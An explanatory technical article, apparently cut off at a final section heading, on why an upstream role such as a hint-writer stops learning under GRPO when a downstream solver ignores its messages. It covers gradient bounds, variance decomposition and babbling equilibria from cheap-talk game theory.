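# Reward-signal collapse in multi-role reinforcement learning: how a role stops learning when another role ignores its output

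## What is multi-role reinforcement learning, and what goes wrong when one role is ignored?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In multi-role reinforcement learning, several language-model steps, each with its own role, work on one task. One role writes something, such as a plan, hint, critique or draft, and a later role reads it and continues the task. The score comes only at the end, so the writer's reward depends on what the reader does with the text. If the reader stops responding to the text, the writer loses the feedback it needs to improve.

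In a system with two roles, a hint-writer reads a maths problem and writes a hint, and a solver reads both and writes an answer. A program gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise, but nobody scores the hint itself. In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) contrast two hints for a problem containing x² − 5x + 6. One suggests factoring the left-hand side, and the other gives the factors, (x − 2)(x − 3). They prefer the first because the solver could have found that strategy unaided, so success with it is more likely to carry over to problems without hints. But if both hints lead to a correct answer, they earn the same final reward of 1.

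In this example, the hint-writer is the upstream role, the solver is the downstream role, and the hint is the message. A continuation is one run of the solver, from a given hint to the final reward.

In *RLAD*, Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025) built a very similar system. One language model reads a problem and writes an "abstraction", a short note on a useful technique, lemma or pitfall. Another model tries to solve the problem given that note. The note's reward is the solver's average success rate with the note. The arrangement can work. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the solver scored 42.45% with abstractions and 38.04% without them.

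### Policies, prompts and weights

A policy is the rule that turns a model's input into its output. It is a probability distribution π_θ(y | x) over outputs y given an input x, where θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A role prompt is the instruction that tells a model which part to play. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes one for a hint-writer. In that prompt, the model is a tutoring assistant that receives the question and its solution and must write three levels of hint, from the key concept alone to substantial guidance, none of which may reveal the final answer.

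The two roles can run on separate models or share a single set of weights. Xia and colleagues use separate models, training a hint-writer that starts from one model alongside a solver that starts from another. *Teach to Learn* (2026), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Tencent, describes one model that writes hints for the problems it has just failed and then tries them again with the hints. This model is a shared policy, and the prompt determines which role it plays. *Visual Para-Thinker++* (2026), a system for reasoning about images, distinguishes a main role, several workers and a summariser only by short role markers in the input. In *WikiLoop* (2026), a builder of reference wikis and a navigator that searches them use the same trainable weights, but the active role sets the prompt, the permitted actions and the reward function.

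Some systems fall in between. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, freeze a base model and train adapters (small add-on sets of weights), either one for each type of role or one for all of them. When roles share trained weights, an update meant for one role also changes the others.

### From a final score to an update

A single reward at the end of a task doesn't show which steps earned it. This is the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as tasks get longer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, cites software-engineering agents that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (word fragments) per task. The simplest response in a multi-role system is to give every role the whole final reward. Zeng and colleagues train this way, but find that a wrong partial answer is rewarded whenever the team's final answer is right.

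To turn rewards into learning, most of these systems use a policy gradient, an estimate of the direction in which to move the weights so that expected reward rises. For a whole output y, the formula that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives comes down to

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The gradient of the log-probability points in the direction that makes the sampled output more likely. The магnitude of A scales the update, and its sign determines whether the update makes that output more or less likely.

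One could use the raw reward for A. But then every output with a reward of 1 would get the same push upwards, even on a problem where all outputs earn 1. Training code therefore subtracts a baseline, a reference level that may depend on the input but not on the particular output. Lambert points out that such a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, since the expected value of a constant times ∇log π is zero, while it can make the estimate much less noisy. When the baseline is the policy's own average reward on that input, the difference is the advantage:

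$$A(x,y) = Q(x,y) - V(x).$$

Here Q is the expected reward after output y, and V is the expected reward before anyone knows which output the policy will produce.

The hint-writer's output is a hint m, and Q(x, m) is the average reward over all continuations from that hint, whether the solver succeeds or fails. The hint-writer can learn about a problem from the final reward only through differences in Q(x, m) between hints.

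### Group-relative policy optimisation

Neither Q nor V is known in practice. Older methods train an extra model to estimate V. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without the extra model. It samples a group of G outputs for one input, collects their rewards r₁ to r_G, and computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

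where std is the standard deviation. Every token of output i receives the same advantage.

Suppose the solver answers one problem four times with the same hint. The possible outcomes look like this (the order of the rewards does not matter):

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
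| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

If one of four answers is correct, the update makes that answer more likely and the three wrong ones less likely. If all four rewards are equal, there is nothing to compare, and the formula gives 0/0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations set every advantage to zero in this case. Others add a small constant to the denominator, which gives the same result. *LEEPS* (2026) calls a group with equal rewards a zero-variance group.

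Groups in which every answer gets the same reward are common when a problem is much too hard or much too easy. If each answer is right with probability p, a group of G answers has equal rewards with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of four, that is 12.5% when p is one half, but about 66% when p is one tenth. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, the size of a GRPO step on a problem is proportional to the group's standard deviation, even though the formula divides by it. Other things being equal, an evenly split group therefore produces the largest step.

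Researchers in this field introduced hint-writing largely to fix zero-variance groups. Xia and colleagues and *Teach to Learn* both use the hint-writer only when every unaided attempt has failed, in the hope that a hint will produce a mix of successes and failures that the solver can learn from.

The hint-writer can have a group of its own. Suppose it writes four hints for one problem, and the solver tries each hint four times. If the success rates are 3/4, 2/4, 2/4 and 1/4, the hints' advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so training favours hints like the one that did best. The comparison is fair because all four hints answer the same prompt. Grouping the solver's attempts takes more care, because its prompt changes with the hint. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Together*, require identical prompts within a group, so they sample several candidates from each role at every turn.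 Zeng and colleagues instead run the whole workflow eight times per problem and compare each role's outputs across those runs.

GRPO's full objective has two further parts. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states it, training maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big].$$

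The ratio ρᵢ is the output's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. Once the ratio has moved more than ε from 1 in the favoured direction, clipping prevents further movement in that direction from increasing the objective.

The last term is the KL penalty, which keeps the model in training close to a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Here it compares the model with the reference copy, and β sets how heavily the difference counts.

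It also qualifies the statement that a zero-variance group has no effect. The reward part of the update vanishes, but a KL penalty, if there is one, still pulls the policy back towards the reference model. Without the penalty, the group contributes nothing to the update. Lambert says many recipes for training reasoning models now leave the penalty out, and Zeng and colleagues train without it.

### Systems built from roles

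The hint-writer and solver are one example of many possible role combinations. Zhao and colleagues train a planner that proposes moves in puzzles such as Sudoku together with an executor that carries them out. They also train a tester, similar to a verifier, that writes unit tests for a coder's programs. Zeng and colleagues study a workflow with a critic and a reviser, in which an evaluator returns a verdict and a critique, and a generator tries again. Another of their workflows resembles a decomposer with solvers, in which an orchestrator proposes a plan, three workers write candidate solutions and a synthesiser writes the final answer. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) has one model both reason and write the criteria for judging reasoning.

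Commercial systems can be far larger. The company Moonshot reports up to 300 sub-agents for its Kimi K2.6 system, as cited by Zhang (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*.

A role can be both upstream and downstream of another. For example, the generator sends a draft to the evaluator, which sends back a critique. Some roles also get part of their reward independently of whether other roles use their output. Zhao and colleagues' tester gets part of its reward when a trusted reference program passes its tests, and it would still get that part if the coder ignored them. The failure discussed here threatens roles that have no such independent reward.

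### How the signal disappears

In the running example the failure has three steps.

1. The solver stops responding to hints. It gives the same distribution of answers to a problem whichever hint it receives.
2. All hints for that problem then earn the same reward on average. A brilliant hint and a useless one have the same Q(x, m).
3. The hint-writer stops improving. A reward that is on average equal for every hint works like a baseline, and so adds nothing to the expected gradient.

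Influence is how much the solver's behaviour changes when the hint changes, and it drops to zero in step 1. Signal variance is the variance of Q(x, m) across the hints for one problem, and it drops to zero in step 2. The only variation left in the reward is continuation noise, which is the variation between attempts that use the same hint. Reward-signal collapse is a convenient name for this sequence, in which a role's signal variance falls towards zero because downstream outcomes no longer depend on what the role writes.

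Rewards can vary within a group even when they carry no information about the hints. Suppose the solver ignores every hint and has an even chance of success on each attempt. Four attempts with each of four hints could still give success rates of 3/4, 2/4, 2/4 and 1/4 by chance. GRPO would compute the same advantages as it did when the hints really differed, +1.41 for one and −1.41 for another, and the update would favour a hint that was no better than the rest. The hint-writer's weights can therefore keep changing long after the reward has stopped depending on its hints.

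Qu and colleagues anticipated much of this sequence when they designed their system. They warned that reinforcement learning might leave the solver "ignoring the abstraction" however useful it was. They also warned that the abstraction-writer would get no meaningful signal if the solver was so strong that it always succeeded or so weak that it never did, and that one role might "drown out" the other's learning signal. They changed the reward in advance for these reasons, and did not report a measured collapse.

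The literature has no single name for the whole problem, though several terms cover parts of it. Xia and colleagues use "advantage collapse", *EP-GRPO* (2026) uses "zero-variance collapse", and *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) uses "zero-variance prompts". All three terms describe a group with equal rewards, regardless of the cause, and none refers to a second role. *Teach to Learn* uses "hinted reward shift" for nearly the opposite problem, in which training comes to favour solving with hints over solving without them. Zhang's survey of multi-agent systems uses "credit diffusion" for a difficulty that arises when every member of a team receives the same credit. Only one of the 84 entries in that survey's collection explicitly estimates how much an individual message affected the outcome.

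## Why does an ignored role stop receiving a learning signal?

A few lines of algebra turn the three steps above into an exact result and also cover the case where hints influence the solver only slightly.

Take one problem x. The hint-writer produces a message m with probability π_θ(m | x), where θ now stands for the hint-writer's weights. The solver's answer y earns a reward R of 1 or 0. As before, Q(x, m) is the expected reward after message m, and V(x) is its average over the messages that the hint-writer might produce:

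$$V(x)=\sum_m \pi_\theta(m\mid x)\,Q(x,m).$$

### The upstream gradient

Assume that the solver has its own weights. Changing θ then changes how often each hint appears, but not what the solver does with it, so only π_θ depends on θ. Since ∇π equals π∇log π,

$$\nabla_\theta V(x)=\sum_m Q(x,m)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(m\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_m\big[Q(x,m)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(m\mid x)\big].$$

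Subtracting the baseline V(x) from Q leaves this gradient unchanged:

$$\nabla_\theta V(x)=\mathbb{E}_m\big[(Q(x,m)-V(x))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(m\mid x)\big].$$

The upstream gradient is thus an average of the messages' scores, the vectors ∇log π, each weighted by Q − V, which is how much better or worse than average its message does. If every message the hint-writer might produce has the same expected reward, Q − V is zero for all of them and the gradient is zero, whether that shared reward is 0.1 or 0.9.

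In practice, training uses the observed reward R instead of Q. This adds noise but doesn't change the expected gradient, because Q is the average of R after a given message.

It remains to connect ignoring a message with a flat Q. Suppose that the reward depends only on the solver's answer, and write ρ(y | x, m) for the probability of each answer. For any two messages m and m′,

$$|Q(x,m)-Q(x,m')|\le \mathrm{TV}\big(\rho(\cdot\mid x,m),\,\rho(\cdot\mid x,m')\big).$$

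TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of answers. If swapping one hint for another changes the probability of any set of answers by at most five percentage points, the two hints' expected rewards differ by at most 0.05. If the solver ignores hints, the distance is zero and Q is the same for every hint. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general form of this inequality to bound how much deleting one agent's message can change a team's expected reward.

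Q can be flat even when the solver uses the hint, because a hint can change every word of an answer without changing the chance that the answer is right.

### How large the gradient can be

A solver that mostly ignores hints leaves small differences in Q. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square sizes, limits what such differences can achieve:

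$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\|\le \underbrace{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_m\big[(Q(x,m)-V(x))^2\big]}}_{\text{standard deviation of }Q}\cdot\underbrace{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_m\big[\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(m\mid x)\|^2\big]}}_{S(x)}.$$

The first factor is the square root of the signal variance. The second, S(x), is the typical length of a score and depends only on the hint-writer. If the standard deviation of Q falls from 0.3 to 0.03 while the hint-writer stays the same, the largest possible gradient shrinks tenfold.

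### The vanishing-gradient theorem

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a related bound for a single language model. For an input x and an output y,

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\|\le 6\,L\,\gamma\cdot\mathrm{STD}_y[r(x,y)]^{2/3}.$$

L is the length of the output in tokens. The model must produce its tokens one at a time through a softmax, which converts a network's raw scores into probabilities. γ measures the largest effect that a small change in the weights can have on those raw scores at any point in an output. Rewards must lie between −1 and 1, but using another bounded range would only change the constant. The theorem makes no assumption about the average reward, so the gradient can vanish even when the model performs very badly.

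The proof divides the outputs by whether their reward is within c of the average. Those outside this range have a total probability of at most STD²/c² by Chebyshev's inequality, and they contribute at most 4Lγ·STD²/c² to the gradient. The rest contribute at most 2Lγc. Setting c to STD^(2/3) gives the bound.

The theorem assumes that the reward is a fixed function of the output, but the same hint can lead to success on one attempt and failure on the next. The theorem still holds for a hint-writer if Q replaces the reward, because the expected gradient depends on the reward only through Q.

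The power of two thirds also makes the theorem's bound looser than it needs to be. In another proof, Razin and colleagues show that the score of a single token has norm at most 2γ. The score of an L-token message therefore has norm at most 2Lγ, and substituting this into the Cauchy–Schwarz bound limits the gradient to 2Lγ times the standard deviation of Q. For a standard deviation of 0.03, this limit is 0.06Lγ, compared with about 0.58Lγ from the theorem.

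The same paper tested whether small gradients matter in practice. In three of the seven datasets of GRUE, a benchmark for text generation, many inputs had a low average reward and almost no spread in reward under the pretrained model. Reinforcement learning changed the rewards of these inputs less than those of others. To test whether poor exploration was the cause, the researchers also built classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the gradient exactly. They first trained models to spread their guesses over several labels, all of which later counted as wrong for some examples. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning could not reach a high reward on these examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training, which shows the model the right answer, reached one quickly.

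Raising the learning rate did not help either, and neither did switching to Adam, the standard optimiser. Razin and colleagues explain that Adam rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so inputs with little spread still contribute almost nothing compared with the others. This explanation applies only when other inputs in the batch have a real signal. If the solver ignores hints on every problem, no input in the hint-writer's batch has one, and Adam will enlarge whatever noise is left.

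Supervised training before reinforcement learning was far more effective. On NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about stories, it raised the final training reward from about 0.10 to 0.54. Better outputs existed, and the model only had to start producing them. But when the solver ignores the hint-writer, no hint would do better than any other, so teaching the hint-writer to write excellent hints would leave Q flat for as long as the solver ignored them.

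### Later bounds

The 2023 theorem describes the gradient at a single moment. A gradient that starts small could in principle grow quickly and let the model catch up. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, ruled this out for training with exact gradients and very small steps. When the reward variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the gradient cannot grow fast. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is then at least proportional to

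$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_y[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where the variance is that of the model at the start of training, averaged over the training inputs. A thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times longer. The result also holds with a KL penalty. It does, however, assume a reward function that stays fixed. A solver that trains alongside the hint-writer can change Q at any time, and so may restore a signal that was missing at the start or remove one that was there.

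*DGRO* (2025) extends the bound to outputs generated by slightly older weights, as is usual in large training runs. The limit on the gradient is then proportional to the cube root of the variance under those older weights, the same power as in the 2023 theorem.

Other papers study right-or-wrong rewards, whose total variance is p(1 − p) when the success rate is p. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives an upper bound of 2BT√(p(1 − p)), where T is the number of tokens and B is the maximum length of one token's score. *R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025) derives a similar bound on the average squared length of the sampled update. Both papers use these bounds to explain why models learn little from problems that are far too easy or far too hard.

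These two bounds can be misleading for an upstream role because they depend on the total spread of rewards. Suppose the solver ignores all hints and succeeds 60% of the time. The square root of p(1 − p) is then 0.49, close to its maximum of 0.5, so the bound is near its largest value even though the hint-writer's actual gradient is zero.

### Signal variance and continuation noise

The law of total variance separates the part of the spread that comes from the hints from the part that doesn't:

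$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(R\mid x)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_m\big[Q(x,m)\big]}_{\text{signal variance}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_m\big[\mathrm{Var}(R\mid x,m)\big]}_{\text{continuation noise}}.$$

Only the signal variance enters the Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the hint-writer's expected gradient.

Averaging several continuations per hint reduces the noise. With c continuations per hint, the variance of the hints' average scores is the signal variance plus 1/c of the continuation noise. Chen and colleagues similarly write each message's average score as the sum of the problem's mean, the message's true effect, and an error that shrinks with more continuations. They measured both variances in working systems. The signal variance for the first message was 0.077 in a chain of two agents and 0.003 in a chain of ten.

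A better baseline cannot replace these extra attempts. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the law of total variance to split the variance of the gradient estimate into parts due to the situation, the action chosen in it, and the path that follows. In a system of hints, these are the problem, the hint and the continuation. Even an ideal baseline that depends on both the situation and the action removes only the part due to the action. If the solver ignores the hint, the noise in a problem's update comes entirely from the continuation.

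### A worked example

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Good hints lead to success 90% of the time when the solver follows them, and poor hints 30% of the time. Half of the hints are good. Without help the solver succeeds 60% of the time. It follows the hint with probability f and otherwise works as if there were none, so

$$Q(\text{good})=0.9f+0.6(1-f)=0.6+0.3f,\qquad Q(\text{poor})=0.3f+0.6(1-f)=0.6-0.3f.$$

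The two values always average 0.6, and each lies 0.3f from that average, so the signal variance is 0.09f². The reward is 1 with probability 0.6 at every value of f, so the total variance stays at 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

Suppose the hint-writer has a single weight, and the logistic function converts that weight into the probability of a good hint. When this probability is one half, the score is 0.5 for a good hint and −0.5 for a poor one, and the gradient is 0.15f.

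| f | Q, good hint | Q, poor hint | Signal variance | Continuation noise | Total variance | Expected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.2175 | 0.24 | 0.075 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.0009 | 0.2391 | 0.24 | 0.015 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |

When f falls from 1 to 0.1, the signal variance falls a hundredfold and the gradient tenfold, but the mean reward and the total spread do not change. If the solver tries each hint once, the rewards in a group are independent draws with a 60% chance of success at every f, so no one could tell from the rewards alone whether the solver follows every hint or none.

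The average reward stays constant because, in this example, good hints help exactly as much as poor hints hurt. If hints helped on balance, the average would fall towards the unaided rate as the solver stopped following them.

The gradient can reach the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, as it does in this example. The standard deviation of Q is 0.3f and the typical score length is 0.5, so the bound is 0.15f, which equals the gradient.

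The noise hardly changes, so a gradient one tenth as large needs about a hundred times as many samples to stand out from it equally well. If the trainer repeats attempts with each hint to reduce the noise, it needs about 266 attempts per hint at f = 0.1 to bring the remaining noise down to the signal variance, compared with two at f = 1.

### Small updates and noisy updates

GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. This can scale up a weak signal, but it enlarges the continuation noise by the same factor because the observed rewards contain both.

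In the smallest possible group, the solver tries one good hint and one poor hint, once each. If exactly one attempt succeeds, its hint gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, so the size of the update doesn't depend on f. At f = 1, only the good hint succeeds 63% of the time and only the poor hint 3% of the time, so about 95% of updates favour the better hint. At f = 0.1, these figures are 27% and 21%, and only 56% of updates favour the better hint. At f = 0, both figures are 24%, and an update is equally likely to favour either hint.

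Larger groups behave in the same way. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* proves that with right-or-wrong rewards, one problem's GRPO update is exactly

$$g=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),$$

where σ is the group's standard deviation, s̄₊ is the average score of the outputs that succeeded and s̄₋ that of the outputs that failed. When the solver ignores hints, σ stays large but the successful and unsuccessful hints are random samples from the same pool. The expected difference between their average scores is zero. In any one group, though, the two averages will differ by chance, and the update moves the weights in that chance direction.

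The typical size of this accidental update is easy to work out. By construction, the squared advantages in a group of G add up to G, unless all rewards are equal. If the hints have no effect on the rewards, each hint's score is independent of its advantage, and the expected squared length of the update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|g\|^2\big]=\frac{1}{G^2}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i^2\,S(x)^2=\frac{S(x)^2}{G}.$$

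In the one-weight example with groups of eight, the typical update at f = 0 is about 0.18. At f = 0.1, the useful part of a normalised update is only about 0.03.

Trying each hint several times reduces the noise in its average score, but dividing by the standard deviation scales that noise back up. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, gives an extreme case in which eight hints are each tried sixteen times. One hint succeeds nine times and the other seven succeed eight times each. The first gets an advantage of +2.65 and the rest get −0.38, the same values as if the first had always succeeded and the others had always failed. If chance could produce such a small gap, it could also decide whether each hint's advantage is positive or negative.

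*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by treating each reward as a true value plus noise. In its experiments, leaving out the division by the standard deviation improved results when rewards were finely graded and noisy, but made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free. For a hint-writer with averaged scores, leaving it out would at least let the updates shrink as the solver makes more attempts. It would change much less with a single right-or-wrong attempt per hint, because the largest possible standard deviation in a group of eight with mixed results is only about 1.5 times the smallest, as *Many Right Answers* calculates. Leaving out the division does not create a signal where Q is flat in either case.

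The exception is a zero-variance group, in which all rewards are equal and the reward part of the update is therefore zero. For an ignored hint-writer, the frequency of such groups depends on the solver's success rate. With groups of eight hints and one attempt per hint, a solver that succeeds 60% of the time produces equal rewards in under 2% of groups, so nearly all of the hint-writer's reward updates are noise. If the solver succeeds 95% of the time, about 66% of groups have equal rewards, and most groups give the hint-writer no reward signal.

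A zero update can occur even when Q is not flat. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* attributes zero updates on hard problems to limited sampling. If good hints lead to success once in a hundred attempts and poor hints never do, most groups of eight attempts contain only failures, but enough further attempts would show which hints are better. When the solver ignores the hints, more attempts cannot help because every hint has the same success rate.

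A KL penalty or an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, continues to change the weights after the learning signal has gone. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, measured this in single agents by sorting training prompts into six equal groups by reward variance. The task gradient grew steadily with the variance, while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms was about the same in all six groups. Prompts with little variance therefore moved the model mainly in directions unrelated to the task.

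If the solver ignores the hint-writer, so that V no longer depends on the hint-writer's weights and only the KL penalty remains in the objective, the best policy is the reference copy. Training would then gradually undo whatever the hint-writer had learned while the solver was still using its hints. Without the KL penalty, the weights drift randomly.

### Four causes of a flat Q

An ignored message is one reason Q may be flat. Other possible reasons are that the solver always succeeds, that it always fails, or that the hints are all equally good.

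| Cause | Q for every hint | Can a different hint change the solver's answers? | Variance of rewards | Reward part of a GRPO update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The solver ignores the hints | Any constant p | No | p(1 − p) | Noise |
| The solver always succeeds | 1 | Possibly | 0 | Zero |
| The solver always fails | 0 | Possibly | 0 | Zero |
| All hints are equally good | Any constant p | Yes | p(1 − p) | Noise |

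A solver that always succeeds may still change its method in response to each hint, but the problem is so easy that the reward is the same whichever method it uses. Nearly perfect success has almost the same effect. If every hint leads to success at least 98% of the time, no two values of Q differ by more than 0.02, and their standard deviation is at most 0.01. Harder problems could restore the learning signal even if the solver responded to hints in the same way.

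A solver that always fails may still be following its hints, writing a different wrong answer for each one. In that case, easier problems, more informative hints or a scoring rule that gives credit for partial progress could restore the learning signal. More sampling would be enough only if the solver sometimes succeeds, and very rare success is hard to distinguish from none.

Hints can be equally good because the hint-writer has already learned its job. It may explain the same useful idea in several ways that help the solver equally, or it may write almost the same hint every time, which leaves nothing to compare. Razin et al. (2023) treat a policy with nearly fixed outputs as a special case of low reward spread, and consider it unlikely in language models outside extreme cases. In both situations, the hint-writer has stopped learning even though the solver depends on its hints. Rewards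 are equal only among the hints it currently writes, and a blank or misleading hint would get a lower reward.

Several causes can act together. A strong solver may succeed on nearly every problem and also ignore hints because it does not need them. Harder problems would make its rewards vary again, but the hint-writer would still have nothing to learn from unless the solver also began to use the hints.

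Rewards alone can distinguish the two cases with no variance, since one gives only ones and the other only zeros. They cannot distinguish ignored hints from equally good ones, because in both cases success varies from attempt to attempt regardless of which hint the solver received. Replacing the usual hints with misleading ones would tell these two cases apart, because the success rate would drop only if the solver had been relying on its hints.

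## Why would one role learn to ignore another?

Ignoring the hint-writer can be a stable outcome for a solver trained on the final reward, even though both roles earn that reward and helpful hints would increase it. Economists explained why in the 1980s, using games in which one player has information and another has to act.

### Babbling equilibria

In a signalling game, a sender observes some fact, called the state, and sends a message. A receiver reads the message and chooses an action. The game is called cheap talk if each player's reward depends only on the state and the action, not on the message itself. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

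Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows more than the receiver. They showed that the sender reveals only which of several intervals the state lies in. *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) restates the result in terms of the number of different actions the receiver takes. This number has a maximum, and an equilibrium exists for every number from one up to that maximum. In the equilibrium with one action, called the babbling equilibrium, the receiver does the same thing whatever the message.

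The 1982 model assumes that the sender always wants a somewhat higher action than the receiver does. Babbling doesn't depend on that conflict. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, gives an argument that covers every cheap-talk game that has an equilibrium at all:

1. Suppose the receiver learns nothing from any message. Its best action is then the one it would choose with no message.
2. Every message now leads to the same action, so the sender earns the same from all of them and may as well choose one without regard to the state.
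3. Messages chosen that way carry no information, so the receiver was right to learn nothing from them.

Besides free messages, the argument requires the standard set-up, which Wolitzky (2024) lays out in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course. The receiver sees the message but not the state, and neither player can commit in advance to a rule for sending or responding. The same messages must also be available in every state. If some message could be sent only when it was true, the receiver could not reasonably treat it as noise, and the argument's first step would fail.

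Common interests do not remove the babbling equilibrium, because none of the three steps involves them. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, illustrate this with a job applicant whose ability is high or low with equal probability. A firm can offer a demanding or an undemanding job. A high-ability applicant in the demanding job earns 2, and the firm earns 1. A low-ability applicant in the undemanding job earns 1, and the firm earns 3. Both earn nothing if the job does not match the applicant's ability.

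If the applicant is honest and the firm listens, the firm averages 2 and the applicant 1.5. If the firm ignores what it hears, it does best to offer everyone the undemanding job, and the averages fall to 1.5 and 0.5. Neither can then improve its average by changing alone. The applicant gains nothing by becoming honest while the firm isn't listening. If the applicant claims high ability at random, half the time, and the firm starts to believe what it hears, the firm assigns jobs at random and its average drops further, to 1.

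When the players have common interests, an equilibrium with full honesty also exists, as Wolitzky notes. A shared reward thus guarantees that a good outcome is available, but not that two players who adjust separately will find it. The usual methods for discarding implausible equilibria do not rule out babbling, because they only restrict how the receiver may interpret messages that nobody sends, and a babbling sender can send every message some of the time.

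Farrell and Rabin themselves call babbling "absurd" as a prediction for this example. People who share a language start from the ordinary meaning of a sentence and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to lie. This objection applies to language models, because a pretrained solver already understands English and starts out reading its hints. Other economists have found conditions under which players end up in informative equilibria. For example, *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) proves that players who repeatedly best-respond to each other converge to a single informative outcome, but the proof requires strategies that respect an ordering of states and messages, and hints have no natural order of that kind.

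*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which matches terms from game theory with terms from reinforcement learning, pairs the babbling equilibrium with "a channel the agents ignore". A hint-writer and solver fit this description closely because they share a reward that does not depend on the hint's wording. The game-theory model assumes that the sender has private information, but the solver usually sees the problem too, so a hint may contain only the result of some extra thinking. The argument still holds, because an ignored hint-writer has no reason to prefer one hint to another, and the solver loses nothing by ignoring hints that are unrelated to what would help.

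### Can learning escape from babbling?

*Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) argues that if a task has a single best policy without communication, the listener should ignore any messages that are close enough to random. Learners may therefore stay in a babbling equilibrium, although the paper notes that it looks unstable because even weak use of the channel by one agent should give the other some learning signal.

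In the job example, a correct match in the demanding job is worth a third as much as a correct match in the other job, so the firm should offer the demanding job only if it is more than 75% sure that the applicant's ability is high. An applicant whose statements are right 70% of the time is informative, but the firm still does best to ignore them. The applicant therefore gets no reward for any improvement in accuracy from 50% to 70%.

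Learning can succeed when there is no such gap. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) replaces the sender in Crawford and Sobel's model with a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm. It proves that every stable long-run outcome is informative when interests are aligned. In the baseline setting, these outcomes achieve at least 98% of the possible gain from communication, even if the sender's first messages are pure noise.

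Their receiver chooses a number and earns more the closer it is to the state, so even slightly informative messages move its choice. This probably explains why their sender escapes and the job applicant does not. They also assume that the receiver always knows the sender's current policy and immediately responds to it perfectly. A solver in training does neither, and its right-or-wrong reward can create the kind of gap that Eccles and colleagues describe. An evolutionary process can also get stuck with a poor language even when sender and receiver want the same thing, as Pawlowitsch showed in a 2008 result that Calvano and colleagues cite.

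### A two-variable illustration

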